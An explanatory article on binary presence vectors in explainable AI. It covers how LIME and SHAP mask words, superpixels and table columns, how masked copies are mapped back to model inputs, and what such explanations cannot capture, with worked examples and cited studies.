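# Binary presence vectors and the gap between interpretable and model input spaces

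## What is a binary presence vector, and why are explanations written in one?

A binary presence vector is a list of ones and zeros that represents an altered copy of a particular input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application. Each position corresponds to a *unit*, a part of the input such as a word or an image region, and holds a 1 if the copy keeps that unit or a 0 if it removes it. Researchers use these vectors to explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. They remove units in many combinations, record the model's output each time, and summarize the results as roughly one number per unit.

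Explanations use binary presence vectors because models and people need different descriptions of the same input. An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the colours, so a picture of 300 by 300 pixels becomes 270,000 numbers. Many text classifiers take in *word embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words and that nobody can read. An explanation in those terms might be that a small rise in the 41st number of the third word's embedding lifts the score by 0.002. Even if that were true, it wouldn't help anyone understand the prediction.

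The *model input space* is the set of inputs that the model can accept, such as pixel arrays or rows of numbers. An *interpretable representation* describes one of those inputs in units that a person can understand, and the explanation is written in those units. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) describes it as an interface between the computer's encoding of a phenomenon and chunks of information that people can digest. Presence vectors are the most common kind of interpretable representation.

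Explaining a prediction in words can help people without technical training spot problems that an accuracy figure hides. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. But when they explained one of its predictions in words, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

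### The LIME procedure

The explanation of the newsgroup classifier came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME treats the model $f$ as a *black box*, feeding it inputs and collecting outputs without using its internal workings. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the probability that the instance $x$ belongs to a chosen class. "Local" means that LIME explains $f$ only near one instance, because a complicated model may behave simply close to a given point even if it has no simple description overall.

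Ribeiro and colleagues write the model's version of the instance as $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, a list of $d$ real numbers, and the interpretable version as $x' \in \{0,1\}^{d'}$, a list of $d'$ ones and zeros. The two lengths are unrelated, so the photograph of 270,000 numbers might have fifty units. Only the second length matters from here on, so $d$, without the prime, will now mean the number of units, and $z \in \{0,1\}^d$ will be a presence vector. The instance itself has every unit present, so its vector is all ones.

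LIME then runs in five steps.

1. Choose the units. For text they are usually words. For images they are *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring, similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm marks out. For a table they can be value ranges, such as an age band.
2. Draw presence vectors. LIME picks at random how many units to keep, then which ones, and repeats this many times.
3. Rebuild an input from each vector. Some rule has to turn the ones and zeros back into a text or picture that $f$ accepts, for example by deleting words or painting patches grey.
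4. Query $f$ on every rebuilt input and record the output.
5. Fit a simple model $g$ to the recorded pairs of presence vector and output, giving more weight to the inputs that lie closer to $x$. This simple model is the *surrogate*, and the user sees it, or rather its coefficients, as the explanation.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because deleting a word is easy but few image models accept a picture with a piece missing. The fourth step takes almost all the computing time. On a laptop in 2016, with 5,000 presence vectors, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, but explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

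Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L_x(g) + \Omega(g), \qquad g \in G.$$

Here $G$ is the family of simple models from which the surrogate may come. That family could contain decision trees or lists of rules, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, in which each unit that is switched on adds a fixed amount to the output. The loss $L_x$ measures how badly $g$ matches the outputs recorded for the instance $x$:

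$$L_x(g) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2.$$

The sum runs over the presence vectors from step 2, and $h_x(z)$ is the input that step 3 builds from $z$. The squared term is the gap between the black box's output and the surrogate's. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between $x$ and $h_x(z)$ grows. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks, so a small $\sigma$ makes the explanation very local.

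The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. A linear model with a thousand non-zero coefficients is no easier to understand than the network it replaces, so LIME allows at most $K$ of them by making the penalty infinite above that number. Solving the problem exactly under this limit is intractable, so LIME approximates the solution. It first selects $K$ units with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. In the paper, $K$ was 10 for the image explanations.

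The two terms conflict, because a surrogate with more freedom can match $f$ better but is harder to read. A lot of later work has addressed this trade-off. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that researchers have concentrated on the choice of surrogate, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) catalogues dozens of LIME variants for images, tables and other data. Most of these variants still use the binary presence vector.

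### SHAP and additive explanations

A year after LIME, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other explanation methods, some of them with quite different origins, all produce a surrogate of the same form:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \phi_2 z_2 + \dots + \phi_d z_d.$$

They called this an *additive* explanation. The number $\phi_0$ is the formula's value when every unit is off, and $\phi_i$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributes when it is on. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this formula the common language of the field's best-known methods, which differ in how they determine the $\phi_i$.

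Lundberg and Lee also introduced the symbol $h_x$ for the rebuilding step, the *mapping back* from a presence vector to an input that $f$ can accept. The subscript shows that each instance $x$ has its own mapping. The all-ones vector is the same for any photograph with a given number of units, so it contains no information about what the photograph shows. The mapping $h_x$ can still turn that vector into exactly $x$ because the mapping itself holds all the information about the photograph.

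Putting the mapping and the model together gives a new function,

$$v(z) = f(h_x(z)),$$

which takes a presence vector and returns the model's output on the input built from it. Where $h_x$ involves chance, for instance because it fills a gap with a random value, $v(z)$ is the average output over the random draws. Call $v$ the *masked-input function*. Sarpong and Commey, following the game theory from which much of this mathematics comes, call it the value function, and regard its choice as often the most consequential one in methods of this type.

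Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), scores each unit using a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. If the units switch on one at a time, the *Shapley value* of unit $i$ is the average change in $v$ when unit $i$ switches on, taken over all possible orders.

For example, consider a classifier that returns the probability that a film review is positive, and a review that consists of the words "not bad". Each word is one unit, so there are four possible presence vectors. The third column gives a hypothetical output for each.

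| Presence vector (not, bad) | Rebuilt input | $v(z)$ | Surrogate $g(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | "not" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | empty text | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding "not" first lowers the output by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding "bad" then raises it by 0.4. Adding "bad" first lowers the output by 0.4, and adding "not" then raises it by 0.7. The average changes are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", so the surrogate is $g(z) = 0.5 + 0.3\,z_1 + 0\,z_2$, which fills the last column. The weight for "bad" is zero because its two changes cancel, not because the word has no effect, since deleting it from the review halves the score.

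Lundberg and Lee justify this average with a theorem that, for a given mapping $h_x$, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. *Local accuracy* requires the scores and $\phi_0$ to add up to the model's output $f(x)$. *Missingness* requires a score of zero for anything absent from the original instance. *Consistency* requires that if the model changes so that a unit's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other units are present, the unit's score must not fall. Because the theorem takes $h_x$ as fixed, it does not help decide what removing a unit should mean.

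Computing Shapley values directly requires $v$ on all $2^d$ presence vectors, which is hopeless beyond twenty or so units. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives the same numbers if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's distance-based weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of units switched on. In practice one then fits the regression to a sample of vectors and accepts an approximation. With four units, a vector with one unit on gets weight 1/4, a vector with two on gets 1/8, and a vector with three on gets 1/4 again. The all-on and all-off vectors get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to be exactly right at both ends, as it is in the first and last rows of the table. LIME's weights behave differently: they favour inputs close to the original, so a vector with nearly everything switched off counts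 for little. Both methods, though, draw presence vectors, rebuild inputs with some $h_x$, query $f$, and fit a linear surrogate to the answers.

### Two functions, $f$ and $v$

Both regressions compare the surrogate only with $v$, at the sampled presence vectors, and not with $f$ across its whole input space. In the toy case, $v$ has four values, while the classifier accepts any text. For a photograph with fifty superpixels, $v$ has about $10^{15}$ values, but they are all outputs for the same photograph with some patches covered. $v$ does not include the model's behaviour on other photographs, or on this one if the camera had moved or the light had changed.

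The terms *fidelity* and *faithfulness*, which many papers use interchangeably, therefore need separate meanings. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces $v$ on presence vectors. It can be measured, and in the table it is poor because the surrogate matches two rows and misses the other two by 0.4 each. *Faithfulness* is how true the explanation is as a statement about $f$. Ribeiro and colleagues conflated the two. They asked that an explanation be "locally faithful", meaning that it must correspond to the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the instance, and proposed to estimate this from the match between $g$ and the recorded outputs on the sampled vectors. That match is fidelity, which amounts to faithfulness only if the masked copies fairly represent the vicinity that the reader has in mind.

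The surrogate describes $v$, but the person who asked for an explanation wants to know about $f$. The mapping $h_x$ connects the two, and somebody chose it, often by accepting a software default.

### Where people use these explanations

Explanations of this form are now routine in some regulated industries. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, presents SHAP and LIME as standard ways to explain a model's decision after the fact, with loan approval as the main example. It cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which SHAP and feature importance (a general ranking of a model's inputs) were the most widely used methods among financial firms. It also reports guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors, under which an insurer could be allowed to deploy a complex AI system on the condition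 that it also deploys a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, with due recognition of the tool's limits. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, is more cautious. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) advises firms against relying too heavily on any single explanation method.

SHAP is the dominant explanation method in medical research. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review from 2026, found 22 studies that used explanation methods, of which 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* also found SHAP to be the most frequent method across 64 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Most of these studies used their explanations to rank predictors across all patients,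 and seldom to interpret the prediction for a single patient.

The insurance supervisors' guidance, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it, includes a sample explanation for customers, based on SHAP, in which driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. SHAP computes these figures from $v$, the prices the insurer's model gives when some of the policyholder's details are missing and replaced by something else, though a policyholder would naturally take them as facts about how the model sets prices.

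## How is a presence vector turned back into something the model can read?

A program turns a presence vector back into a model input by combining it with a stored copy of the original instance. It keeps the parts marked 1 and deletes or replaces the parts marked 0. For text and images this normally gives one result, but for tables the usual software draws random values, so the same vector can produce many different rows.

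A *forward* mapping goes the other way, from an input to its presence vector. Explainers for text and images hardly need it because they start from vectors. It matters more for tables, where it can assign a vector to any row of a dataset.

### Text

By default, LIME's text explainer uses a *bag of words*, according to the package's documentation, so it treats every occurrence of a word as the same unit. The review "good food, good price" therefore has four words but only three units: "good", "food" and "price". The vector (0, 1, 1) deletes "good" in both places and leaves "food, price". Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that if "good" appeared ten times, a single zero would delete all ten.

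A different setting treats each word position as a separate unit, so the review has four units. A zero then replaces the word at that position with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ", so the vector (0, 1, 1, 1) gives "UNKWORDZ food, good price". With this setting, a word can matter the first time it appears but not the second. The documentation recommends it only for classifiers that use word order or for character-level explanations. The bag of words remains the default, although almost every modern language model uses word order.

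The vector (0, 1, 1) doesn't record that "food" comes before "price" or that there is a comma between them. The package therefore keeps the original string, along with an index of where each word occurs, and cuts the unwanted words out of it. Sokol and Flach add that the mapping must also store any preprocessing. If the units are word stems, for example, "wait" represents both "waiting" and "waited", and the mapping must record which form appeared where. Otherwise, the all-ones vector would produce a text that the user never submitted.

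Some classifiers need a further conversion, because they take in numbers computed from the text. Mardaoui and Garreau study LIME with one such conversion, TF-IDF, which gives each word $j$ in a dictionary the number

$$\frac{m_j r_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 r_k^2}}.$$

Here $m_j$ is how often the word occurs in the document, and $r_j$ is larger for words that are rare in the whole collection. The denominator rescales the list so that the squares of its entries add up to one. If the three words in the review are equally rare, "good" gets 0.82 and the other two get 0.41 each. Deleting "good" shrinks the denominator, so the other two rise to 0.71 each. The number for "food" is then almost three quarters larger, although its unit stayed on. Any change this rise causes in the model's output counts as an effect of deleting "good".

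Language models use another conversion because they take in a sequence of whole numbers, each identifying a *token*, which is often only a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text and might turn "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". If the units are words, the mapping edits the text before the tokenizer converts it, so one zero can remove three tokens. The placeholder "UNKWORDZ" causes a problem because it is an odd string that the tokenizer will probably break into meaningless fragments.

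Software that applies LIME to language models therefore tends to use the model's own *mask token*, a special token that stands in for hidden words in some models' training. *Source code for lime_text*, from the explanation library DIANNA, takes a user-supplied tokenizer that must have a mask token and be able to both split text into tokens and join them back into text. Another library, ferret, uses tokens as the units. It writes the token numbers out as a string, so that LIME treats each number as a word, then either replaces every "UNKWORDZ" with the mask token's number or removes it. According to a comment in the code, masking and removing give different results, and the choice is left to the user.

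Ferret cannot yet handle an empty string when it removes tokens, according to a second comment in its code. Empty strings do occur, because LIME's text sampler, as Mardaoui and Garreau describe it, is equally likely to remove any number of words, from one to all of them. For a review with three units, a third of the samples are empty.

### Images

Images can't get shorter, so a zero has to put other pixels where the old ones were. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write the rule as

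$$x_u = z_j\,\xi_u + (1 - z_j)\,\bar\xi_u$$

for every pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$. In their notation $\xi$ is the original image, $\bar\xi$ is a replacement image of the same size, and $x$ is the image that the mapping builds. Because $z_j$ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms always vanishes, and each pixel comes either from the original or from the replacement. For a colour image the rule applies separately to red, green and blue.

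Suppose an image has four grey pixels, with brightness 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two form one superpixel and the last two form another. If the replacement image gives each superpixel its average brightness, its pixels are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The vector (1, 0) keeps the first superpixel and replaces the second, which produces 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3.

The mapping has to store the original pixels, the replacement image and a label identifying each pixel's superpixel. For a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels, that means 270,000 colour values for each image and 90,000 labels.

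Descriptions of LIME's replacement image vary. The 2016 LIME paper mentions greyed-out regions, but there it is describing how it displays finished explanations. Lundberg and Lee write that LIME replaces a superpixel with an average of neighbouring pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the package fills each superpixel with its own mean colour by default, and that the user can choose a single fixed colour instead. The package's documentation for `hide_color`, the setting that controls the replacement, consists only of the word "TODO". The choice of fill colour can change an explanation considerably, because a patch of snow filled with its own mean colour still looks like snow.

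Unlike the text sampler, the image sampler flips a fair coin for each superpixel, so nearly always about half of them stay on. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's examples, the photograph has 72 superpixels. About 95% of the images built from it would keep between 28 and 44 of them, and the model would almost never receive a nearly intact picture.

### Tables

A model that expects a number for age can't read a loan application with the age deleted, so we first need to define what absence means. For numerical columns, Sokol and Flach consider and reject using the exact value as the unit. If a food product contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g, the unit is present in any other product with exactly 70 g and absent in all the rest, so products with 0 g and 100 g count as the same. People are more likely to think in terms such as "high sugar content".

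LIME therefore divides each numerical column into ranges, or *bins*. In Sokol and Flach's example, the cut points are 40 and 80, which gives three bins: below 40, from 40 up to 80, and 80 or above. The explained value, 70, falls in the middle bin. The forward mapping turns any other value into 1 if it falls in the same bin and 0 if it doesn't, so 45 becomes 1, while 30 and 95 become 0. A column of categories, such as country of origin, needs no bins, and a value becomes 1 if it matches the explained category.

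Going back is harder. A 0 for sugar means only that the value lies below 40 or at 80 or above, and the model needs an actual number. The program picks one of the other bins at random and then draws a value inside it. Suppose the table also has a salt column with cut points at 1 g and 2 g, and the explained product has 1.5 g. The vector (1, 0), which keeps sugar and switches off salt, could produce any of these rows:

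| Draw | Sugar (g) | Salt (g) | Presence vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.3 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 74 | 2.6 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 41 | 0.8 | (1, 0) |

None of these products contains 70 g of sugar, even though the sugar unit is on. A 1 restores only the bin that held the original value, and LIME draws a new value from that bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The package splits each column at the training set's quartiles into four bins with about the same number of rows, and records each bin's mean and standard deviation. To make a new row, it picks one of the four bins for each column with equal probability. It then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, truncated at the bin's edges, and writes a 1 in the presence vector if the explained instance falls in the same bin. *Explainability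 Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the draw within a bin as uniform, but the difference hardly matters here because the value is random either way.

The package creates the row and its vector together. The result is the same as first drawing a vector, with each unit having a 1/4 probability of being on, and then mapping that vector back.

For text and images, the all-ones vector maps back to the original instance exactly, as Lundberg and Lee require of $h_x$. For tables, it maps to a row whose values are drawn at random from the same bins as the original's. LIME partly offsets this by requiring the first entry in its sample to be the original row, but that is one entry out of 5,000 by default.

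The mapping depends almost entirely on the instance's bins. Two products with 41 g and 79 g of sugar that match in every other column fall in the same bins, so they get the same explanation apart from random noise, even if the model treats them very differently. But a product with 81 g may get a completely different explanation from one with 79 g, because a cut point lies between them.

### Why repeated explanations differ

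*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), an earlier version of their study, describes the mapping for a given text or image as one-to-one, provided that the preprocessing and the replacement colour stay fixed. There is a small exception for images. When switching off a superpixel means replacing it with its mean colour, a superpixel of one uniform colour doesn't change, so two different vectors give the same picture. The mapping is still deterministic because each vector gives only one picture.

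A table mapping is random only if its rule for filling in values is random. A program could restore the exact value of 70 for every 1 and insert the column's average for every 0, which would make the mapping deterministic. LIME's table mapping is random because its units are ranges, and a range doesn't specify a single number. Image mappings can also be random. Sokol and Flach tested several that paint switched-off superpixels in a new random colour each time.

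A random mapping makes the masked-input function $v$ harder to measure. For text, a single query to the model gives $v(z)$ exactly, but for tables $v(z)$ is an average over all the rows that the vector could produce, and a single query gives the output for just one of them. For example, the three products in the table above might score 0.35, 0.62 and 0.47 on a model of healthiness. Averaging more draws reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many queries.

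A program could query all 1,024 presence vectors for a text with ten different words or a table with ten columns, but only the explanation for the text would be the same on every run.

LIME samples the vectors instead of trying them all, so explanations of text and images also vary between runs. Two runs may also divide the same photograph into slightly different segments, because the segmentation algorithm uses a random seed that the package picks anew each time unless the user sets it. Explanations of tables vary further because LIME draws random values inside the bins.

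Garreau and von Luxburg ran the table version 100 times on the same instance and plotted the spread of each coefficient. Because even the ranking of the coefficients could change between runs, they reported all of them, not just the top five. They also proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of sampled rows grows, as long as the model's outputs are bounded. A user who sees unstable explanations can therefore sample more rows, though this requires more model queries. Fixing the random seed requires fewer queries, but it only repeats the same draws, and a different seed would still give a different explanation.

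### Sampling real rows first

Sokol and Flach suggest avoiding the random mapping for tables by starting with complete rows, for example from a dataset, and applying only the forward mapping, which is deterministic. The program computes each row's presence vector, stores it with the row, queries the model on the row, and fits the surrogate to the vector and the output. It never has to generate a value for a 0 because the real value is stored. They compare this to remembering the word order of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph.

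If the program uses the same rows each time, it also gets the same explanation each time. Rows from real data also avoid a problem with LIME, which draws each column independently and can combine values that never occur together. But the stored pairs only help a program that starts from rows. If a method needs the output for a particular vector that no stored row has, the program has to fall back on random values.

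Sokol and Flach warn that this approach gives up some locality and diversity. Drawing presence vectors directly lets a program control how many units stay on, so it can produce many near-copies of the instance. Real rows are seldom that close. Suppose a table has ten unrelated columns, each cut into quartiles. On average, a real row shares two or three bins with the explained instance, and only about one row in 2,400 shares eight or more. If a fair coin set each unit instead, about one vector in 18 would have eight or more ones. Some combinations of ones and zeros may also be missing from the data.

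The loss is small compared with LIME's default, though, because LIME also picks each of the four bins with equal probability, so its near-copies are just as rare. *Explainability Fact Sheets* describes the resulting sample as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, and adds that LIME compensates by giving nearby rows more weight. This compensation is weak, because with the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg give and the default width in the package's documentation, a row that shares no bin with the instance still gets about 41% of the weight of a row that shares every bin.

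Sokol and Flach address the loss of locality by sampling rows from a clearly defined region around the instance. Someone must then decide how large to make it, and in a small dataset the region may contain very few rows.

### SHAP's expectation over missing values

SHAP also fills gaps with values from elsewhere, but it doesn't use bins. For a table, the unit is the whole column, and a 1 restores the exact value. A 0 means that the value is unknown. Lundberg and Lee define the masked-input function as the output one would expect from the model given only the known values:

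$$v(z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is the set of units that are on, $x_S$ is the instance's values for those units, and $X$ is a random input from the data. For the food product and the vector (1, 0), the mapping keeps sugar at 70 g and draws a salt value from products with that much sugar. Like LIME's mapping for tables, this one fills each gap with a random value, and the results are then averaged. Formally, Lundberg and Lee let $h_x$ return an input with gaps, and they take an average because most models can't accept gaps.

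If all the units are off, $v$ is the model's average output over the whole data distribution, so this average is SHAP's $\phi_0$.

The expectation is hard to compute in this form. A dataset may contain no other product with exactly 70 g of sugar, let alone one that also matches in several other columns. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer two successive approximations:

$$v(z) \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx f\bigl(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr),$$

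where $\bar S$ is the set of units that are off. The middle expression assumes that the columns are independent, so the salt value can come from any product, however much sugar it contains. The expression on the right also assumes that the model is linear. It inserts the average salt content and queries the model once, which makes the mapping deterministic. The expressions can give very different scores when the assumptions fail.

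Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's mapping as equivalent to the expression on the right. The match is loose for images, because LIME averages the pixels within one patch rather than averaging over many photographs. The equivalence doesn't hold for the tabular version that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed, which draws random values from bins, so a 1 doesn't restore the exact original value.

The expectation is a fixed number, but software usually has to estimate it from a limited set of rows. If the software draws a new set for every run, SHAP scores vary between runs for the same reason that LIME's do.

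An older method that Lundberg and Lee discuss, *Shapley regression values*, avoids filling gaps by training a separate model on every subset of the columns. A 0 then means that the model was trained without that column. Ten columns require 1,024 models, and almost all the outputs come from models other than the one that made the prediction being explained.

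## What can a presence vector not express?

A presence vector records only which parts of a particular input remain in a copy of it. It can't represent anything the input lacks, such as a word that doesn't occur in it, or a property of the input as a whole, such as word order. These limits would remain even if a program could remove any part without side effects.

### Inputs that masking never produces

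With $d$ units there are $2^d$ presence vectors, so a deterministic mapping can build at most $2^d$ inputs. For a text with 15 distinct words, that is 32,768 texts, all made by removing words from the original. By comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{60}$ texts of 15 words.

Call the inputs that the mapping can build the *reachable inputs*. If two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the same output on all of them, then for every presence vector $z$

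$$v_1(z) = f_1(h_x(z)) = f_2(h_x(z)) = v_2(z).$$

LIME and SHAP use the model only through $v$. The units, the sample of vectors and the weights depend on $x$ and $h_x$, not on the model. Two models with the same $v$ therefore get the same explanation from the same sample, however much they differ on inputs that $h_x$ never produces. If $h_x$ is random, this argument works only if the models agree on every input it could draw.

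Suppose two classifiers estimate whether an employer should invite a job applicant to an interview. Classifier A starts at 0.3, adds 0.4 if the application contains "nurse" and adds 0.2 if it contains "intensive". Classifier B computes the same score, but halves it if the application contains the name "Aisha". The application to explain is "Nurse with ten years in intensive care", which has seven distinct words and therefore 128 reachable texts.

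| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse with ten years in intensive care" | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| "Nurse with ten years" | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| "ten years in care" | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| "Aisha, nurse with ten years in intensive care" | 0.9 | 0.45 | No |

Both classifiers get a weight of 0.4 for "nurse", 0.2 for "intensive" and zero for the other five words. The surrogate matches all 128 outputs, so its fidelity is perfect, but it is the same for the classifier that discriminates and the one that doesn't. Explaining the application in the last row would reveal that classifier B discriminates, because deleting "Aisha" from that application doubles the score. An auditor can therefore learn more by explaining many applications, if some of them contain the name.

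Real image models also respond to things that are missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. They tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron or channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the kind of patch that suppressed the neuron most. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. The effect was weaker in ViT-B/16, where random patches accounted for about 40% of the drop.

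The suppressing patches often showed a closely related class. For instance, channels that responded to Border Collies were less active when features of a Leonberger, another dog breed, appeared. Hesse and colleagues judged this pattern by eye from examples, but it makes sense for a classifier that has to separate similar breeds. An explainer that covers parts of a Border Collie photograph can't add a Leonberger's muzzle, so it can't detect that the muzzle's absence raised the score.

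Overlooking this kind of evidence can leave a dangerous fault in place. In a second experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant case did. They applied a standard correction, which trains the network to give the patch little importance when it predicts "benign". The corrected network recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% when the researchers added one, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When they also penalized the patch's influence on the "malignant" score, the network recognized 43% of malignant lesions with a patch.

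An explanation of a malignant photograph from that training set would have no unit for the patch, because the photograph contains no patch. Hesse and colleagues solved this problem by explaining the "malignant" score on benign images, which do contain the patch. They used methods based on gradients (how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel), but their solution would also work with masking. It roughly doubled the computation in their experiment, and with many classes it would require much more.

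Identical explanations, then, don't show that two models are alike, and models that make similar predictions on ordinary inputs can still have different explanations. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, adapted several image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. Several predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the accuracy that the noise in the ratings allowed. But the explanations of different networks, including those from LIME, generally agreed only weakly. The networks may have relied on different cues, in which case their explanations should differ.

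### Properties that belong to no single unit

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The brown tint is in every superpixel, so covering one leaves it in all the others.

LIME would still produce an explanation for such a model. Suppose the "retro" score is the share of the picture that is sepia. If the removal proxy is plain grey, covering a superpixel lowers the score in proportion to its area, so a large patch of sky gets the biggest weight even though the score doesn't depend on its being sky. If the proxy is the superpixel's own mean colour, the replacement is sepia too, so the score never changes and every weight is zero. A user might conclude from the first explanation that skies look retro, and from the second that the picture doesn't affect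 the score.

A presence vector could include a unit for the tint, and switching it off would turn the whole picture to neutral colours. But somebody would have to suspect the tint before adding the unit, and people often use explanations to find out what to suspect.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME and SHAP on models that relied on such properties. The researchers collected photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance could not predict the label. They then altered part of every photograph in one class by shifting the hue, changing the brightness, blurring it, or adding noise or a watermark. Of their 100 networks, 70 scored over 95%, which was possible only by using the alteration.

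None of the five explanation methods consistently put all the credit on the altered area. SHAP did best, but when the alteration covered 40% of the picture, it put about 69% of the credit there on average, compared with 40% for random scores. Even with a perfect result, a user would have had to guess what most of the alterations were, because a heat map that highlights exactly the area with the shifted hue looks the same as one for a model that recognizes the shape of whatever is in that area.

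In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find faults of this kind. They trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The heat maps they tested came from gradients, not from masking, and were less effective for the blur than for the tag or the stripes. In their study of 200 people, none of the explanation methods helped those who hadn't been told what to look for.

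Word order is also a property of the whole input. Deleting words leaves the rest in their original order, so the explainer can't test how the model would respond to a different order. Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of neighbouring words as units, which would let "not bad" count as a single unit. This captures some of the dependence between words, but the explainer still never tests "bad" before "not".

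*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show how much presence vectors can leave out by ignoring order. A player draws items from a pile, and a hat is worth 3 points if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth nothing, since all the hats come before the bag and gloves score only as a left and right pair. Deleting items can't change that, so $v$ is zero for every presence vector and every item has a Shapley value of zero. But the same six items would be worth 9 points if the bag came first.

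OrdShap rearranges the units before it switches some of them off. For each unit, it then reports the average contribution over all positions and how that contribution changes as the unit moves later in the sequence. In a model that reads hospital records and predicts whether a patient will stay three days or more, reordering one patient's tests and medications often reversed the prediction. Ordinary SHAP had given a bedside glucose test in that record a high score, but OrdShap attributed most of the test's importance to its position.

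This extra information takes a lot of computation to obtain, because $d$ units have $d!$ possible orders as well as $2^d$ presence vectors. Ten units have more than 3.6 million orders. Hill and colleagues therefore estimate the scores from samples. Some reordered records may also be medically impossible, and we can learn little about real patients from the model's response to those.

In LIME's default text setting, a presence vector cannot express how many times a word occurs, because all occurrences are kept or deleted together. Suppose an email contains "free" three times. One spam filter reacts to a single "free", and another only to three or more. Every rebuilt email has either three occurrences or none, so the filters agree on all of them and get the same explanation. Treating each word position as its own unit distinguishes the filters, because deleting one "free" then changes the output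 of the second but not the first.

### Amounts and merged values

A presence vector marks each unit as on or off, so it can't express a small change in a numeric value. SHAP keeps the exact value when a unit is on, but its score still doesn't show what a small change would do. With only one column, the score is the model's output for the instance minus its average output. If an applicant's income of £30,000 gives an approval probability of 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income scores +0.1 whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the probability.

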